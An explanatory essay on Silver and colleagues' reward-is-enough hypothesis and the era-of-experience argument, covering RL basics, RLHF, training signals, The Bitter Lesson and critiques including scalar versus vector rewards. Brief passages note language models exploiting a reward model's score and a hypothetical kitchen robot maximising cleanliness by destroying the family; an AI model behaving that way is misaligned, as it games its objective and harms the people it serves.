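# The reward-is-enough hypothesis and the era-of-experience argument

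## What is learning from reward, and how does it differ from learning from human data?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis in *Reward is enough*. They suggested that one can understand perception, language and the other abilities that make up intelligence as serving a single purpose, maximising reward. They also conjectured that machines that learn well from reward could become generally intelligent. In 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the paper's four authors, added a forecast, the era-of-experience argument. They predicted that AI systems, which have for some years learned mainly from text and other data that people made, will again learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. Both claims come out of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn by trial and error to obtain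 more reward.

All four authors made their careers in reinforcement learning. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for work that founded the field. Silver led the team at the AI company DeepMind that built AlphaGo, the program that beat a top Go professional in 2016. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup worked at DeepMind while they were professors at the University of Michigan and McGill University, respectively.

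### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, and everything else is the environment, which receives each action and returns an observation. Silver and colleagues count only the decision-making as the agent, so a robot's arms and cameras belong to the environment. In their notation, the agent is a function, Aₜ = α(Hₜ), that selects the action at time t based on the history Hₜ of all observations and actions so far. The environment is also a function, Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), that determines the next observation from the history, the action and chance, represented by ηₜ. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which may assign probabilities to several actions instead of choosing one.

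The reward is a special observation, a single number that the agent receives at every time step and that measures progress towards a goal. In chess, it could be 0 on every move until the last, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. That number doesn't identify which move won or lost the game. In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the correct answer for every example, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to try actions to find out how good they are. It also has to keep trying some that look worse, in case its estimates are wrong. The formalism treats the reward as computed outside the agent, even when the hardware that computes it is inside a robot's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent should not be able to change it. This separation is an assumption that someone has to enforce in a real machine.

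What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the total of its rewards over time. The usual form is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since chance plays a part, the agent maximises the expected return, the average over the ways things might go. Other totals are possible, such as a plain sum over a fixed number of steps or the average reward per step. Discounting has the convenience that, for any γ below 1, an endless run of bounded rewards still has a finite total: a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

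The choice of the discount factor γ can change which action is best. Suppose an agent in a maze must choose between two doors. The left door gives a reward of 5 immediately and ends the run. The right door leads to a corridor that gives rewards of 0, 0 and 10 over three steps. Going left has a return of 5 whatever γ is, while going right has a return of 0 + 0·γ + 10γ². With γ = 0.9, the return from going right is 8.1, so the agent should go right. Below about γ = 0.71, it should go left; at γ = 0.5, for example, going right returns only 2.5. The rewards are the same in each case, so a goal in reinforcement learning consists of both the rewards and a rule for weighing near ones against distant ones.

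### Value functions and world models

An agent at the fork cannot see the 10 at the end of the corridor. Most RL methods handle this by learning a value function, which estimates the return to expect from each situation. A situation's value should equal, on average, the next reward plus γ times the value of the next situation. The agent can therefore use one estimate to correct another without waiting for the final outcome, a practice called bootstrapping.

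Suppose that in the maze γ = 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and each new estimate replaces the old one. On the first trip down the corridor, the agent learns only that the last cell is worth 10. On the second trip, it uses that estimate to record 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the cell before the last. On the third trip, it records the correct value of 8.1 for the right-hand door. An agent that waited until the end of the run could have corrected all three estimates after one trip, but this method doesn't work for tasks that never end.

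This agent learns what its choices are worth without learning the maze's layout. An agent can instead learn a world model, which predicts what each action leads to, and use it to plan. After a single trip, an agent with a model can simulate the corridor and use the reward of 10 to update the value of its choice at the fork, without walking the corridor again. It therefore needs less real experience, but it needs more computation, and an outdated model can lead to poor plans. If somebody later opens a shortcut, an agent whose model lacks it will keep planning the long way round and may never look for it. Many systems combine the two approaches, using real experience both to correct their values directly and to improve the model.

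### Three sources of a learning signal

Learning from reward does not require human data. A program can start with random play and a scoring rule. Language models started with human data instead, and they now learn from three kinds of signal.

Language models are first pretrained on text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. Every token in the text serves as a correct answer, so the model gets constant feedback without anyone having to label the data. But its predictions don't affect what comes next in the document. The model learns what people wrote in a situation, which may not be what would have worked.

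The second signal is human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The language model then practises against that score. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the standard objective is to maximise

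E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second term measures how far the current policy π has drifted from the policy π₀ it started with, and β sets the price of drifting. Without that term the model tends to find answers that score well with the reward model and no longer please people. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 that set the pattern, needed little data by the standards of pretraining: about 10,000 examples of good answers to imitate, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for the RL stage.

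RLHF is reinforcement learning only in a limited sense. Each episode is one prompt and one answer, the answer does not affect which prompt comes next, and there is usually no discounting because there are no later steps to discount. Lambert considers it very distinct in practice from traditional RL. The reward also reflects a rater's opinion. For example, a rater scores a plan for a chemistry experiment on how good the plan looks, without anyone running the experiment.

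The third source is outcomes in an environment. The simplest kind is the verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check of whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, a proof checker accepts a proof, or a program passes its tests. Tülu 3, an open model recipe from 2024, used about 10,000 prompts of this kind for a final refinement. Such training was central to DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese laboratory released in January 2025. A preliminary version, R1-Zero, applied it directly to the base model with no human demonstrations in between, though the base model had itself been trained on human text.

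A mathematics problem with a single checked answer is barely more of an environment than a prompt in RLHF. Longer tasks more closely resemble the textbook picture of an agent that acts, observes and acts again. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces figures from one day of a production training run at Microsoft AI. The median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and a single turn, while the median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Where no automatic check exists, developers often have another language model grade the result. Such a grade is again an opinion, so some of what is now called RL in environments has the weakness of the second signal.

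A current model learns from these signals in sequence. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes one of the best-documented examples, a 375-billion-parameter model trained at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The model first learned to predict the next token over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then over another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material that included records of agents at work. The team then trained five copies by reinforcement learning, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining when appropriate. Each copy acted in an environment such as a software sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. Finally, the team merged the five sets of weights into one model and trained it to imitate demonstrations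 in the areas where it was still weak.

"Human data" is a loose name for pretraining text, since machines write some of it. The K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining text this way. Much of the machine-written text used in pretraining reworks or extends human writing, and models still learn from it by prediction, but the supply no longer depends only on how much people have written.

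It is harder to say how much each signal matters. Pretraining took most of the compute for the K2 model, but its share has shrunk at the largest companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Lambert, estimates that pretraining falls from 67% of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while RL and other training after pretraining rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections. Compute is a poor measure of where a model's knowledge comes from, because an RL run uses a lot of it to generate and grade long attempts, and an hour and a half of work may produce only one number as a reward.

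### The reward hypothesis and "The Bitter Lesson"

The use of a single number is based on the reward hypothesis, an older claim of Sutton's that Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates to 2004. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can usefully be understood as maximising the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and a scalar is a single number, as opposed to a list of scores for different aims.

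Under the reward hypothesis, any goal can be expressed as maximising some reward. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is the separate claim that an agent pursuing one such reward in a rich environment will develop the abilities of intelligence along the way.

Somebody could accept either claim and reject the other. A single number might fail to capture certain goals, yet an agent with a simple reward such as food might still need perception, memory and planning to get it. Much of the ambition of reinforcement learning nonetheless comes from the older claim, the reward hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that the computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy was right about intelligence and Sutton about goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient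 for building AI. This inference provides no method for solving it and no estimate of how much experience a learner would need.

Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the methodological background to both papers. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of growing computation eventually outperform others by a wide margin. He argued that researchers try to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which is satisfying and helps in the short run, but later stops helping and even gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which scales up search (looking through many possibilities) and learning. The argument assumes that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially, so a method that looks wasteful at the start of a project may be the best one a few years later.

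Sutton's first case is chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Some twenty years later, Go programs succeeded in a similar way by combining search with self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. In speech recognition, statistical models outdid systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s, and deep learning later moved further away from such built-in knowledge. Computer vision researchers gave up hand-designed edge and shape detectors for neural networks. Sutton's second lesson is that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods that let a machine discover those contents for itself.

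Brooks (2019) disputed Sutton's essay within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. The essay's four successes were chosen in hindsight, so they cannot show how often the general method lost. The vision example also fits the lesson less well than the essay suggests, because by Sutton's own account modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. Their designers built in the fact that an object remains the same object when it moves across the image.

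The more important limit here is that the essay favours learning in general, of which learning from reward is only one case. Speech and vision systems, for example, improved by training on large collections of examples that people had recorded and labelled. Pretraining on text only partly fits the lesson, because it is a simple method that has kept improving with more computation, but the model mostly absorbs what people have already found out, and Sutton wanted machines that make their own discoveries. The 2021 paper extends the preference for general methods to objectives, replacing a separate goal for each ability with a single reward. The 2025 paper treats human text much as the essay treated hand-written chess knowledge, as something that helps at first but eventually limits progress.

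## What does the reward-is-enough hypothesis claim, and could it be wrong?

*Reward is enough*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, contains two claims. The hypothesis is that the abilities of intelligence can be understood as serving reward. This is a claim about how to explain those abilities, and it applies to a squirrel, a person or a machine, however each acquired them. Silver and colleagues leave open how the agent works inside. The conjecture is a prediction about engineering, that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments will in practice become generally intelligent. The conjecture could be false even if the hypothesis is true, for example if learning by trial and error took too long to be practical.

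"Enough" means that reward is sufficient, but other methods could also work. A machine that acquired some ability by imitating people would therefore not refute either claim.

### The argument from demand

The paper's key word is "demand". It gives no formal definition, but the argument works if an environment demands an ability whenever no agent can obtain the most reward available there without it. The case for the hypothesis then runs as follows:

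1. Rich environments, such as the natural world, demand many different abilities.
2. Behaviour that maximises reward in an environment meets that environment's demands.
3. So behaviour that maximises reward in a rich environment shows those abilities.

Given this meaning of "demand", maximising behaviour meets the demands by definition. The claim that rich environments demand the abilities in question is factual and could be wrong. The conjecture also assumes that a learning agent can get close enough to the maximum for the demands to matter. Silver and colleagues argue that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to increase its reward, it must ultimately acquire whatever abilities its environment repeatedly demands. The main difficulty is whether an agent can keep improving in this way.

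"Reward is enough" claims that abilities arise as a means to some practical goal, without anybody rewarding them directly, and that many different goals would produce much the same abilities. The paper distinguishes this from the trivial claim that a designer who can choose any reward can produce almost any behaviour, for instance by rewarding the agent for each object it names correctly.

The first example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to store them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels about their location. That takes perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence, though the reward measures only hunger. Even handling the nuts is hard, because they vary in size and shape, the weather changes, and the squirrel ages and gets hurt.

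The second example is a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness, perhaps judged by occasional human inspections. It has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones amid clutter and glare, and remember where things are. It also needs language, because conversation helps it predict messes, and social skill, so that it can persuade children to make less mess. If the reward were the user's praise instead of cleanliness, the robot would need most of the same abilities.

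The pebble collector is an extreme example of the idea. It is an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects, a goal nobody would choose in order to produce intelligence. It can get a few pebbles by recognising and grasping them. To get more, it has to find beaches and understand tides, and to get a great many it may have to recruit people, drive vehicles, quarry stone, invent machines and build a company.

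Silver and colleagues argue that the single goal of maximizing reward can explain why an ability arises, whereas the usual practice of defining each ability by its own goal does not. For example, an animal needs to tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten, but defining perception as sorting images into classes doesn't explain why that distinction matters. A single goal would also explain how the abilities work together, which is a problem for anyone who builds them separately.

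### From reward to particular abilities

Researchers usually train perception by teaching a system to label examples correctly, and they often count every error equally. For an agent that maximises reward, how much an error matters depends on what the agent is doing. Mistaking a crocodile for a log is worse for a swimmer than for a walker. Looking also takes time and energy, so the agent has to decide when looking is worthwhile. And it can act in order to perceive, as people do when they feel for something in a pocket.

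Game theory often defines good social behaviour as an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. "Reward is enough" instead treats other agents as part of the environment, which the agent learns to predict and influence. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. But against someone who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each, an agent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points per round. If the opponent adapts, the agent has to become unpredictable again, so pursuing reward can also lead it to bluff and hide information.

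Silver and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that text prediction had made progress on grammar, summaries and dialogue, but argued that it might still miss much of what people do with language. For example, a salesperson adapts a pitch to the buyer, and two people carrying an awkward load talk about what they can both see. They proposed that an agent learns to use language because words change what others do and so bring it more reward. They added that a new disease or technology may require language that no existing text contains. Models that start from text prediction have since progressed much further than this argument suggests. Their progress weakens the case that language requires reward, but it doesn't weaken the claim that reward would be enough.

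Generalisation usually means carrying a solution over from one task or data set to another. The paper argues that a single long life also requires it, because a fruit-eating animal meets new trees every day and may have to cope with injury or drought, and nothing marks where one task ends and the next begins. Imitation in machine learning usually relies on a record of a teacher's actions, but a baby watching its mother has no such record and must work out how her body corresponds to its own, what she is trying to do and what not to copy. General intelligence is the limiting case. If experience is varied enough, even a reward for battery life requires so many subgoals that the agent must be flexible enough to achieve almost any goal.

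In each case, "Reward is enough" shows that an ability would help, but not that no agent could earn as much reward without it. The wording partly reflects this. The paper says the squirrel "presumably" needs its abilities, and it only "speculate[s]" that reward could drive the broader kinds of imitation.

### Concessions and rejected alternatives

"Reward is enough" concedes that an agent may need some knowledge from the start. A newborn gazelle cannot learn to run from lions by trial and error, because the first error may be fatal. Evolution has to supply that knowledge, as a designer would for a machine. But no brain could start with all the knowledge that every possible life requires. An early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, hunt or farm, go blind, or live through a war. The richer the environment and the longer the life, the more of its knowledge an agent has to learn.

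Silver and colleagues also give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need (its sample efficiency), and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. A six-digit combination lock is close to such an environment. If the only reward is for opening it, a wrong code gives no hint about the right one, so an agent that never repeats a code needs about 500,000 attempts on average. Silver and colleagues reply that in most environments an agent can also learn from value estimates, predictions of what it will observe and the behaviour of other agents. They present efficient learning in complex environments as an unsolved challenge for the field.

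"Reward is enough" considers several alternatives to reward and argues that each is insufficient by itself. An agent that only predicts has no basis for choosing an action. An agent that imitates people learns mostly what people already do in pursuit of human goals. Offline learning is similarly limited by its fixed data set. A large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to contain the steps for building a nut harvester, and the agent cannot try things out to correct its mistakes. Evolution fits within the paper's framework, with reproductive success as the reward and mutation and recombination as the method, but machines may have other goals and use other methods. The paper also rejects surprise minimisation, a theory from neuroscience, because the theory offers no way to direct an agent towards an arbitrary goal.

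The argument that prediction alone is not enough is sound but narrow, because a predictor may need only a modest addition, such as a goal stated in words, before its predictions can guide action. The nut-harvester example is also weaker for human data than for squirrel data, because human records include engineering manuals.

### Is the argument circular?

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measure success at goals by reward, then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares this with the candidate in Molière's play who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

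The objection that the hypothesis is circular is largely right about general intelligence. If general intelligence means flexibly achieving many goals, and a rich environment is one where high reward requires flexibly achieving many goals, the conclusion only repeats the premises. But the objection fails for particular abilities such as memory or colour vision. Nobody defines these as the maximisation of reward, so whether a given reward in a given environment requires them is a question of fact, and the answer may be no.

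The objection that the hypothesis is vague is harder to answer. The paper doesn't specify how rich an environment has to be, so a defender could excuse any failure by calling the environment too poor. Doina Precup co-teaches a reinforcement learning course at McGill University whose slides discuss the paper by Silver and colleagues. The slides name the natural world as a rich enough environment and describe most environments used in RL research as "definitely NOT rich enough". If so, most existing experiments can neither refute nor support the hypothesis. The slides also present the paper as a thought experiment and suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" may be a better title, which drops the emphasis on reward.

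### One reward in two environments

The pebble collector shows how much the environment contributes. Suppose an agent in the natural world picks up one pebble by hand every six seconds, or 600 an hour. If each pebble weighs 50 grams, a digger that shifts a tonne of shingle a minute moves 1.2 million pebbles an hour, 2,000 times as many. The agent can greatly increase its reward by learning to find better beaches, use machines or organise other people.

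The same agent, with the same reward and learning method, might instead be in a room with a button that dispenses one round pebble per press. If each press takes a second, the best policy is to keep pressing, which earns 3,600 pebbles an hour. This takes no memory, planning or language, and hardly any perception. An agent that had those abilities would earn no more, and would earn less if using them took time away from the button.

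Since the reward is the same in both places, the difference in abilities comes entirely from the environment. Silver and colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that reward is enough in rich environments. But their paper's title then leaves out the environment's contribution. The agent's body also matters, and they define it as part of the environment. An oak and a squirrel live in the same wood, but the oak would gain nothing from remembering where the nuts are, because it cannot move.

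Suppose, finally, that the button stands on the beach. The digger earns 333 times as much reward as pressing the button, so an agent with a long enough horizon should leave the button and work towards a digger. A learning agent may never discover this, because it would have to give up a steady reward for a long period of training and building that earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999 per second, a pebble an hour from now counts for less than 3% of a pebble now, and leaving the button is worthwhile only if the agent can have the digger running within about 97 minutes. Otherwise, pressing the button forever is the best policy, even in the natural world.

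### When a simple habit earns most of the reward

An agent can also fall short of the maximum and still do well. Suppose a meal appears each morning under one of two trees, the oak on 90% of days and the beech on the other 10%, and an animal has time to visit only one. An animal that always goes to the oak earns an average of 0.9 meals a day, while one that can see the food from a distance earns 1. Eyesight therefore adds at most 0.1 meals a day, and an animal needs it only to earn more than 90% of the maximum.

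Mediocre eyesight is worth nothing at all here. Let q be the probability that the animal's eyes identify the right tree. On a day when they indicate the beech, going there is the better choice only if

0.1q > 0.9(1 − q)

which means that q has to be above 0.9. An animal whose eyes are right 85% of the time should still go to the oak every day, so it gains nothing from its eyes until they become very good. At 92% accuracy, following its eyes earns 0.92 meals a day instead of 0.9. A learner that simply compared its average takings would need about 1,600 days of each policy to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. And if good eyes and the brain to use them cost 0.12 meals a day to run, going to the oak blindly is the best policy there is.

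With twenty equally likely trees, the same habit yields only 0.05 meals a day, and any eyesight better than chance helps. The argument from demand therefore applies only in environments where simple habits do badly, and complicated environments aren't always like that. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) gives the example of the honeycomb, whose regular structure comes from many bees following a simple built-in rule and measuring distances with their bodies.

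A theorem helps to show when an agent needs more than habits. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals on request, each made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent: for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. They prove that anyone who can observe how this agent chooses between goals can work out, approximately, what each action does in each situation. If an action leads to some outcome with probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

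√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Since the agent is competent, its choice reveals which goal is more likely to succeed, and enough such choices give an estimate of the probability. For an outcome with P = 0.5, an agent that is perfect on goals of 51 steps must contain enough information to estimate P to within 0.10. For an agent half as successful, the margin is 0.14, or 0.07 if it does that well on goals of 201 steps. So for long tasks, even an agent that often fails needs an accurate model of its world, though it may not need to know about rare events. For goals that concern only the next step, Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour reveals no such model. The choice between the two trees is a one-step task, which is why a habit does so well there.

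*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that observe only part of their environment. These theorems are the best formal support for the argument from demand, but they cover only one ability, knowledge of the world. They don't show that the agent uses that knowledge to plan. They also assume an agent with many goals, whereas Silver and colleagues' agent has a single reward, and whether that reward requires many long subgoals depends on the environment.

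### How much behaviour does reward explain?

Glukhov, a researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, denies that the kitchen robot must acquire the abilities that Silver and colleagues list, because it could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. The example shows that the reward leaves open which abilities appear. It doesn't show that reward fails to produce intelligence, since such a robot would still need considerable ability. Language and tact with children are on the list only because Silver and colleagues assume that the family stays and keeps cooking. Glukhov concludes that a designer has to add constraints, which bring human intelligence into a system that was meant to need only a reward.

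His broader objection is that reward explains little of what people do. A typical innovator can expect to gain almost nothing, or even to lose a little, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit. Many people commit crimes although lawful work would earn them more over a lifetime. A theorist can account for these cases by adding "calling" or "fulfilment" to the reward, but is then inferring the reward from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

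The best reply is that the hypothesis doesn't equate people's reward with money. People may have inherited rewards for status, novelty or excitement, and these, together with poor foresight, could produce both the failed founder and the burglar. To test this explanation, a defender has to measure the reward independently, for example from choices in other settings, and then use it to predict behaviour. Chen (2026) sees the same difficulty in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, noting that internal rewards explain behaviour after the fact and are hard to measure in people. Chen also argues that defining intelligence by reward favours greedy agents over patient ones. This misreads the definition in *Reward is enough*, where the agent maximises its cumulative reward, so two marshmallows later can outweigh one now.

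Glukhov and Roitblat both see the hypothesis as a return to behaviourism, the school of psychology in which B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement. Silver and colleagues answer that their agent can build and use an internal state, but Glukhov points out that behaviourists never ruled such states out. The linguist Noam Chomsky raised a more serious problem for Skinner. A person looking at a painting might say "Dutch" or "crooked", or suggest lunch, and Skinner could explain each response only afterwards, by supposing that some feature of the painting had once been paired with a reward for those words. A reinforcement learning model with a stated reward, environment and learning method avoids this problem because it makes predictions in advance, but the paper's descriptions of the squirrel and the kitchen robot make no such predictions.

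Some abilities may be by-products that did not arise for the sake of reward. Roitblat illustrates this with the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The architect chose the arches, which left roughly triangular spaces between them that artists then decorated. The hypothesis can allow for by-products if it claims only that an agent's abilities as a whole serve reward. But then it doesn't explain why a particular ability exists, and explaining that was supposed to be its advantage.

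One of Glukhov's counterexamples favours the hypothesis. Web-building spiders see poorly but are very sensitive to vibration, which is expected if abilities develop where their benefits exceed their drawbacks. Glukhov replies that benefits and drawbacks of different kinds have no common unit. Vamplew and colleagues make a similar objection in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), arguing that intelligence involves conflicting objectives that a single number may not capture.

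### Evolution and inherited rewards

Natural selection seems to be the best evidence for the hypothesis. TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021) treats it as proof that the idea is sound, because mutation and selection, with survival as the ultimate reward, produced eyes, brains and eventually language. But animals don't learn from survival or reproduction. For example, a squirrel receives no signal when its grandchildren survive. Selection acts on a population over many generations, while each animal learns during its own life from signals that its brain produces, such as hunger and pain.

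Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, had already worked out this distinction. (Satinder Singh later co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They use a fitness function F, which gives a score to an agent's whole life history h. The best reward function is

r* = argmax E[F(h)]

where the maximum is over possible reward functions r, and h is the history of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn from those it might encounter. Evolution can be thought of as searching for r*. The agent itself tries to maximise r, and F affects it only through which rewards it inherits.

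The best r may look quite different from F. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, or cross an electrified grid to explore, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Interest in exploring also persists when food stops following, whereas an interest that came only from an association with food should fade. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made curiosity rewarding in its own right because animals that explored left more descendants.

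Natural selection produced the squirrel's eyes, its grip and much of its brain, so a hungry squirrel burying nuts is no evidence that an agent could acquire such abilities by learning from hunger. Silver and colleagues anticipate this objection and suggest that fitness may explain the brain of a human baby, while learning from an internal reward explains how it becomes the brain of an adult. That keeps the hypothesis intact, but "reward" now refers to two quantities, one that selection maximises and one that the animal learns from.

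The conjecture has a bigger problem, since someone has to supply a machine with what evolution supplied to animals. TechTalks points out that a robot's limbs and cameras already embody prior knowledge, and that kitchens have handles and cupboards designed for human bodies. Rerunning evolution in a simulation would avoid such shortcuts but would take enormous resources. Starting from conditions four billion years ago would need the most computation, while starting from eight million years ago would need an accurate copy of a world with millions of interdependent species. Roitblat notes that even AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go without human games, received the rules and a search procedure from its designers.

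Roitblat concludes that reward can select among alternatives but cannot create them. A mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat, because no sequence of mouse movements amounts to flight. But this limit is looser than it sounds for behaviour made up of many steps. An agent with ten possible actions has 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty steps, and its designer will have thought of very few of them. An agent can learn from reward only what its actions and senses allow, but that may include behaviour nobody designed.

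Glukhov also questions whether evolution maximises anything. Most genetic variation is neutral, and evolution has no general tendency to produce more complex organisms. Even if fitness is the reward, natural selection supports the conjecture less than TechTalks suggests. The same process in the same natural world has produced a far greater mass of plants and bacteria than of animals that plan. Natural selection shows that maximising fitness can lead to general intelligence, but gives little reason to think that it usually will.

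### What would count against each claim?

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis would be a varied environment, comparable to the natural world, in which agents obtain the highest possible reward without an ability that Silver and colleagues say they need. Evidence against it would also include an ability that persists in intelligent agents even though losing it would not reduce their reward. Researchers could test for both in simulations by disabling one ability, letting the agent adapt and measuring how much reward it loses. One such result would refute the claim about that ability. If many abilities were dispensable, reward would no longer be a good general explanation of intelligence. A failed training run would not count against the hypothesis, because the hypothesis doesn't depend on how agents learn.

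The clearest evidence against the conjecture would be a powerful RL agent that never developed memory or language and whose reward stopped rising despite much more experience and computation, in an environment where another agent earned more by using one of those abilities. The second agent is needed to show that the missing ability would have helped. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) gives a reason to expect such failures, arguing that external reward alone does not guide an agent towards the general internal representations it needs for open-ended problems. Researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as a powerful agent and a rich environment, because otherwise a defender could always say that the agent was not powerful enough or the environment not rich enough.

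The concession about innate knowledge also makes success harder to interpret. If knowledge from pretraining counts as supplied by a designer, a language model that learns first from human text and then from reward is an RL agent in the paper's sense, and its achievements support the conjecture. But the model may have acquired most of its abilities by predicting human text, a method that "Reward is enough" considers insufficient. A fair test would need an agent that lacks the ability in question when it starts learning from reward.

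## Can a single number express every goal?

Silver and colleagues argue that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as a preference for or against risk. Vamplew and colleagues, who study agents with several rewards, dispute this in *Scalar reward is not enough*. An animal has to eat, drink, avoid pain and get on with its neighbours, and doing better at one often means doing worse at another. If its reward is a single number, it must pursue either one of these aims alone or some combination of them. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the combination loses something, and that an intelligent agent should instead receive a vector, a list with one number for each objective.

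### Food, water and the weighted sum

Suppose an animal can spend its day in three ways. Policy A yields 10 units of food and no water, policy B yields no food and 10 units of water, and policy C yields 4 units of each. The animal needs both, so C is best. A designer who wants a single reward might pay w for each unit of food and 1 − w for each unit of water, with w between 0 and 1. The three policies then earn

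A: 10w  B: 10(1 − w)  C: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

A earns at least 5 when w is at least ½, and B earns more than 5 when w is smaller. C earns 4 under any weighting, so it never scores highest. Yet C is a sensible compromise, since neither A nor B beats it on both counts. C loses under a weighted sum because it lies below the midpoint between A and B, which is 5 units of each. If C yielded 6 of each, it would score highest under equal weights.

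The simplest reply is to change the formula. If the reward at the end of the day is the smaller of the animal's two totals, min(food, water), then A and B get 0 and C gets 4. That reward is still a single number, so the example is an objection to weighted sums, not to scalar rewards in general. The designer can also give the reward during the day, whenever the smaller total rises. An animal that has eaten 3 units and drunk 2 would get 1 for its next unit of water and nothing for the one after that.

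The minimum has to apply to the day's totals. An animal that never eats and drinks at the same moment has a minimum of 0 at every step, so C would earn nothing either if the formula applied step by step. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes applying a formula to totals from applying it to the rewards at each step, which makes sense when a combination is dangerous even for a moment.

Using totals makes learning harder. Most RL methods estimate the value of a situation from the value of the next one, with a rule called the Bellman equation. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that a non-linear formula such as the minimum breaks this rule, because what a drink is worth now depends on what the animal has already had. The rule works again if the agent treats its running totals as part of its situation. If each total is a whole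 number from 0 to 10, tracking two needs multiplies the number of situations by 121, and tracking five multiplies it by 161,051.

Suppose the animal alternates, following A one day and B the next. It averages 5 units of each, so the minimum of its averages is 5, which beats C, but its minimum on every day is 0. Alternating is better if the animal can store food and water, while C is better if a day without water kills it. Researchers distinguish the scalarised expected return, which applies the formula to the averages, from the expected scalarised return, which applies the formula to each episode and then averages the results. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrates the difference with medical treatment. Each patient has only one illness to get through, and gains nothing from a treatment that does well on average across patients but fails each of them in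 some respect. *AETDICE* (2026) points out that the two criteria lead to different optimal policies and need different optimisation methods.

Only the second criterion can always be expressed as a scalar reward. Suppose the animal tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and B. Under any single reward, the expected reward of the toss is the average of the rewards for A and B, so it can't be higher than both. But under the minimum of the averages, the toss scores 5, while A and B each score 0. So no reward for the day's events can express this goal, however complicated its formula. If the days belong to one life, the designer can solve the problem by setting the reward to the minimum of the lifetime totals. This doesn't work when the average is taken over different individuals or over possible chance outcomes.

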